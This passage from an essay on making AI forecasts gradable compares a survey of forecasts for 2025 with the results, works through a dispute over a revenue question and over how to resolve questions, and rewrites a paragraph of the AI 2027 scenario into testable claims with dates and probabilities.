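The speedup of engineers is just as hard to measure. In November, Cotra reported in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12, far above Greenblatt's 1.75 and higher even than the September figure in the table. Greenblatt's figure covers engineering and Cotra's covers research labor in general, though, so they measure slightly different things. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers whom AI tools slowed down thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. Cotra also calculated a speedup of about 10, starting from METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall progress had doubled, but she called the result very uncertain.

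Full automation looks further off. Most of the methods that Lifland and colleagues used in November predict a superhuman AI researcher in July 2027 or later, and powerful AI would have to do more than research AI. Anthropic's date is therefore still more likely wrong than right, but 6% now looks too low. Greenblatt also seems to have underestimated how much AI progress as a whole would accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

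The table would be more useful if it ranked its signs, so that readers knew which to follow when they conflict. It also needs substitutes for measures that can no longer be used. Greenblatt's test of task length relied on METR's time horizons, which he proposed halving to account for the messier work inside a company. He warned that METR might run out of hard enough tasks by the end of 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since reported that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

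Nobody at Anthropic agreed to the test, and its chief executive has become less precise about dates. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if AI's scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which could mean the middle of 2028. A grader should still hold Anthropic to the date it gave in March 2025.

A deliberate slowdown would be harder to grade. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and Greenblatt's test has no exception for this. If Anthropic slows down and misses its date for powerful AI, it may say that it could have built it on time. Both sides could have prevented that dispute by agreeing on a rule in 2025.

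### A survey instead of a story

Asking forecasters for numbers from the start, as a survey does, avoids much of this. In December 2024 the AI Digest, a website run by Sage, opened a survey with eleven questions about the end of 2025. Five were about the best score on a benchmark, four were about whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of a particular risk, and the other two were about revenue and public concern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analyzed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

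The 421 respondents came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. They were fairly junior, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The survey therefore measures how well people who expect fast progress can forecast. It is a reasonable baseline for *AI 2027* but not a sample of expert opinion.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
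|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human experts' level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, basic computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
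| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Three of the four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings have been resolved, and in each case OpenAI raised the rating. The median forecasts had been 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

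Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, so their calibration can be checked in a way that a story's can't. Across the seven numerical questions they gave 906 usable intervals, and about 77% of those contained the result. That is close to the ideal 80%, but the share ranged from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 58% on revenue. Because there were only seven outcomes, a surprise on one question would have put the result outside many respondents' intervals at once.

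Precise questions also let forecasters notice their own mistakes early. Cotra, who came third in this survey, made new numerical predictions in January 2026. A month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

### The revenue dispute

Cotra did badly on the 2025 revenue question, predicting about $17 billion. The question asked for annualized revenue, but she had taken it to mean revenue for the whole year, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. At first she thought this explained her error. Then she remembered that she had multiplied the survey's starting value by the growth she expected, so the misreading had not affected her number.

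She came to doubt the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI put the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, with $5.5 billion from OpenAI and $0.9 billion from Anthropic.

The correction reduces the respondents' error about growth. Their median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting value they saw. The same growth from the corrected value of $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure explains roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. Revenue grew to about 4.8 times its starting value, not the 6.5 times implied by the survey's numbers. The result of $30.4 billion did not change, and the $16 billion forecast is still a miss, but the corrected comparison is a better test of whether the respondents understand the AI business. Asking for growth as well as revenue could have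 avoided the problem, as could naming the source and month of the starting value and promising to publish any correction.

Other questions had similar problems. The starting score for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own testing and the result from Epoch AI's, whose scores tend to be lower. For RE-Bench, the result came from one model on five of the seven tasks, because nobody had tested some models that might have done better. The OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis, and the benchmark's developers had changed most of the tasks in a July update. A question writer should therefore specify the version of the test, who runs it, and the deadline for corrections.

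### Dates with two ends

The survey used one date for everything, but Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, dated each of his predictions separately. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He marked each one "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049. Some have both a "no earlier than" and a "by" year. For example, he expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040.

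Brooks promised to review the list every New Year's Day until 2050. He leaves the original predictions unchanged and adds dated comments beside them, so readers can see what he said and how he later interpreted it. The most recent scorecard appeared on 1 January 2026.

Brooks's format makes clear which way a prediction can fail. "No earlier than 2030" is wrong only if robot hands arrive early, and "by 2040" only if they arrive late, so nobody needs to decide afterward how much lateness to forgive. However, a list made up mostly of "no earlier than" predictions favors a skeptic, because each comes true even if the event never happens. Brooks also gave no probabilities. A forecaster could add them by giving, for example, a 10% chance that the event happens before the first date and a 90% chance that it happens by the second. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for an automated coder would then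 read "no earlier than January 2027, by April 2030".

The format doesn't help with loose wording. Several of Brooks's predictions are about "driverless" taxis, and in later scorecards he discussed how often remote staff have to help such cars. He grades his own predictions, so he decides how much remote help a car can get and still count as driverless.

### Letting someone else decide

Forecasting platforms appoint a judge before the outcome is known and allow the judge to decline to give a verdict. Metaculus doesn't score "ambiguous" questions, where the facts remain unclear, or "annulled" ones, where the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them.

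The AI Digest also annulled its fourth question about OpenAI, on whether the company would raise its rating for the risk of AI persuading people. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, so there was no rating to check. Annulling the question was fair to the respondents, who had given a rise a 40% chance, but it discarded their forecasts about persuasion. The AI Digest could have kept the question gradable by naming a backup judge in advance, such as a panel that would decide whether OpenAI's best model met the old definition of "high" risk if the company removed the category.

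This would also have reduced OpenAI's power over the result. All four questions asked what the company would say about its own models, and some respondents lowered their probabilities because they thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher risk.

Anthropic's rules for itself are a harder case, with a written test and an outside reviewer. According to Cotra, its policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's public report, but not the redacted evidence, and thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but not on its investigation.

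Both can cite METR's estimate of about 2, but the estimate can't settle the matter because the range around it extends well below the threshold. The policy would need to specify whether a best estimate of 2 is enough, or whether the company must be, for example, 80% sure that the true value meets the threshold.

A similar disagreement concerns the models of July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The reviewers had far better access than most graders. According to Lorica, a small team spent eleven weeks on the wider investigation and interviewed about 15 employees. But because of the redactions, readers can't check much of the argument for themselves.

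When the evidence is public, several judges are better than one. The rate at which Lehner and colleagues' two judges agreed implied that each was right about 88% of the time. A majority of three such judges would be right about 96% of the time if their mistakes were independent:

0.88³ + 3 × 0.88² × 0.12 = 0.96

More judges won't help if they all take "widespread" to mean something the author didn't. Judges should therefore agree on what a prediction's terms mean before the predicted date, without seeing the forecaster's probabilities.

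Language models are an increasingly practical alternative. Spicer's trial with o3-mini went poorly, but that model couldn't search the web. In January 2026, researchers at FutureSearch described a system that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and resolved them months later by searching for the answers. They estimated that it resolved about 95% of them correctly. The questions were written to have clear answers, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a model would grade "the hype is building".

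Even a 5% grading error rate matters for confident forecasts. If 90% of the claims that a forecaster puts at 90% come true, the Brier score for those claims is 0.09. If the grader gets a random 5% of the verdicts wrong, only 86% of the claims will appear to have come true, and the score will worsen to 0.12. A person should check at least the verdicts that count against a confident forecast, plus a random sample of the others so that the corrections don't all favor the forecaster.

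An author who uses a model as the grader can publish the exact model and instructions along with the forecast, then test them on dozens of invented outcomes, which would be hard to do with a human panel. If the model gives different verdicts on the same invented news story, the wording needs work, and the author still has time to change it.

### One paragraph, rewritten

The mid-2025 chapter of *AI 2027* opens with about seventy words on AI agents. Advertisements present them as personal assistants. People can ask them to order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, and the agents ask for confirmation before buying anything. They are more advanced than OpenAI's Operator agent, released in January 2025, but "struggle to get widespread usage".

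Here is how the authors could have made five of these claims gradable in April 2025. The probabilities are invented.

| Claim | Test | Dates (2025) | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements call them personal assistants | At least two of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft use the phrase "personal assistant" on the launch page of an agent that operates a computer | 1 May to 31 August | 60% | Archived copies of the pages |
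| They can order a burrito | An agent on public sale completes at least 14 of 20 scripted food orders, with no help except confirmation | Last two weeks of August | 50% | Recordings by a tester named in April |
| They check before buying | The agent asks before paying in at least 90% of the orders that reach checkout; void if fewer than ten do | Same trials | 90% | Same recordings |
| They are more advanced than Operator | An agent scores at least 48% on OSWorld, ten points above Operator | By 31 August | 80% | Results on the April version of OSWorld; if there are none, the tester runs it |
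| They struggle to get widespread usage | Fewer than 10% of American adults used such an agent in the past week | First week of September | 90% | A poll of 1,000 adults, with the question published in April |

If the probabilities were right, the expected Brier score would be about 0.17. Readers would also have known that the paragraph as a whole was unlikely to be correct. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five come true is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 19%.

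Grading would still require some judgment. The poll has a margin of error of about two points near the threshold, so the criteria would need to include a rule that the published figure decides. The usage test also misses part of the claim's meaning. "Struggle" suggests that companies are pushing the agents and people aren't interested, but the claim would pass the test even if nobody had tried to sell them.

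The table is nearly three times as long as the passage and much duller. Readers can picture someone asking a computer for a burrito, but they probably wouldn't finish a scenario made of tables. Running the trials and the poll also costs money. Authors could keep the story and put the tests in a supplement, as long as the story refers to them clearly enough that readers don't mistake its details for certainties.

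The loss of breadth is harder to avoid. Nobody can poll the Chinese leadership on whether it is "starting to feel the AGI", and spies' plans leave few public records. A scenario restricted to claims that come with tests would resemble the AI Digest's survey, whose eleven questions did not cover China or espionage.

Authors can limit the work by writing tests only for claims on which they expect informed people to disagree. In this passage, the comparison with Operator needs no test, because hardly anyone in April 2025 doubted that the next agents would be better. It is worth paying for a poll to test the claim about usage, because many companies were betting that agents would catch on quickly.
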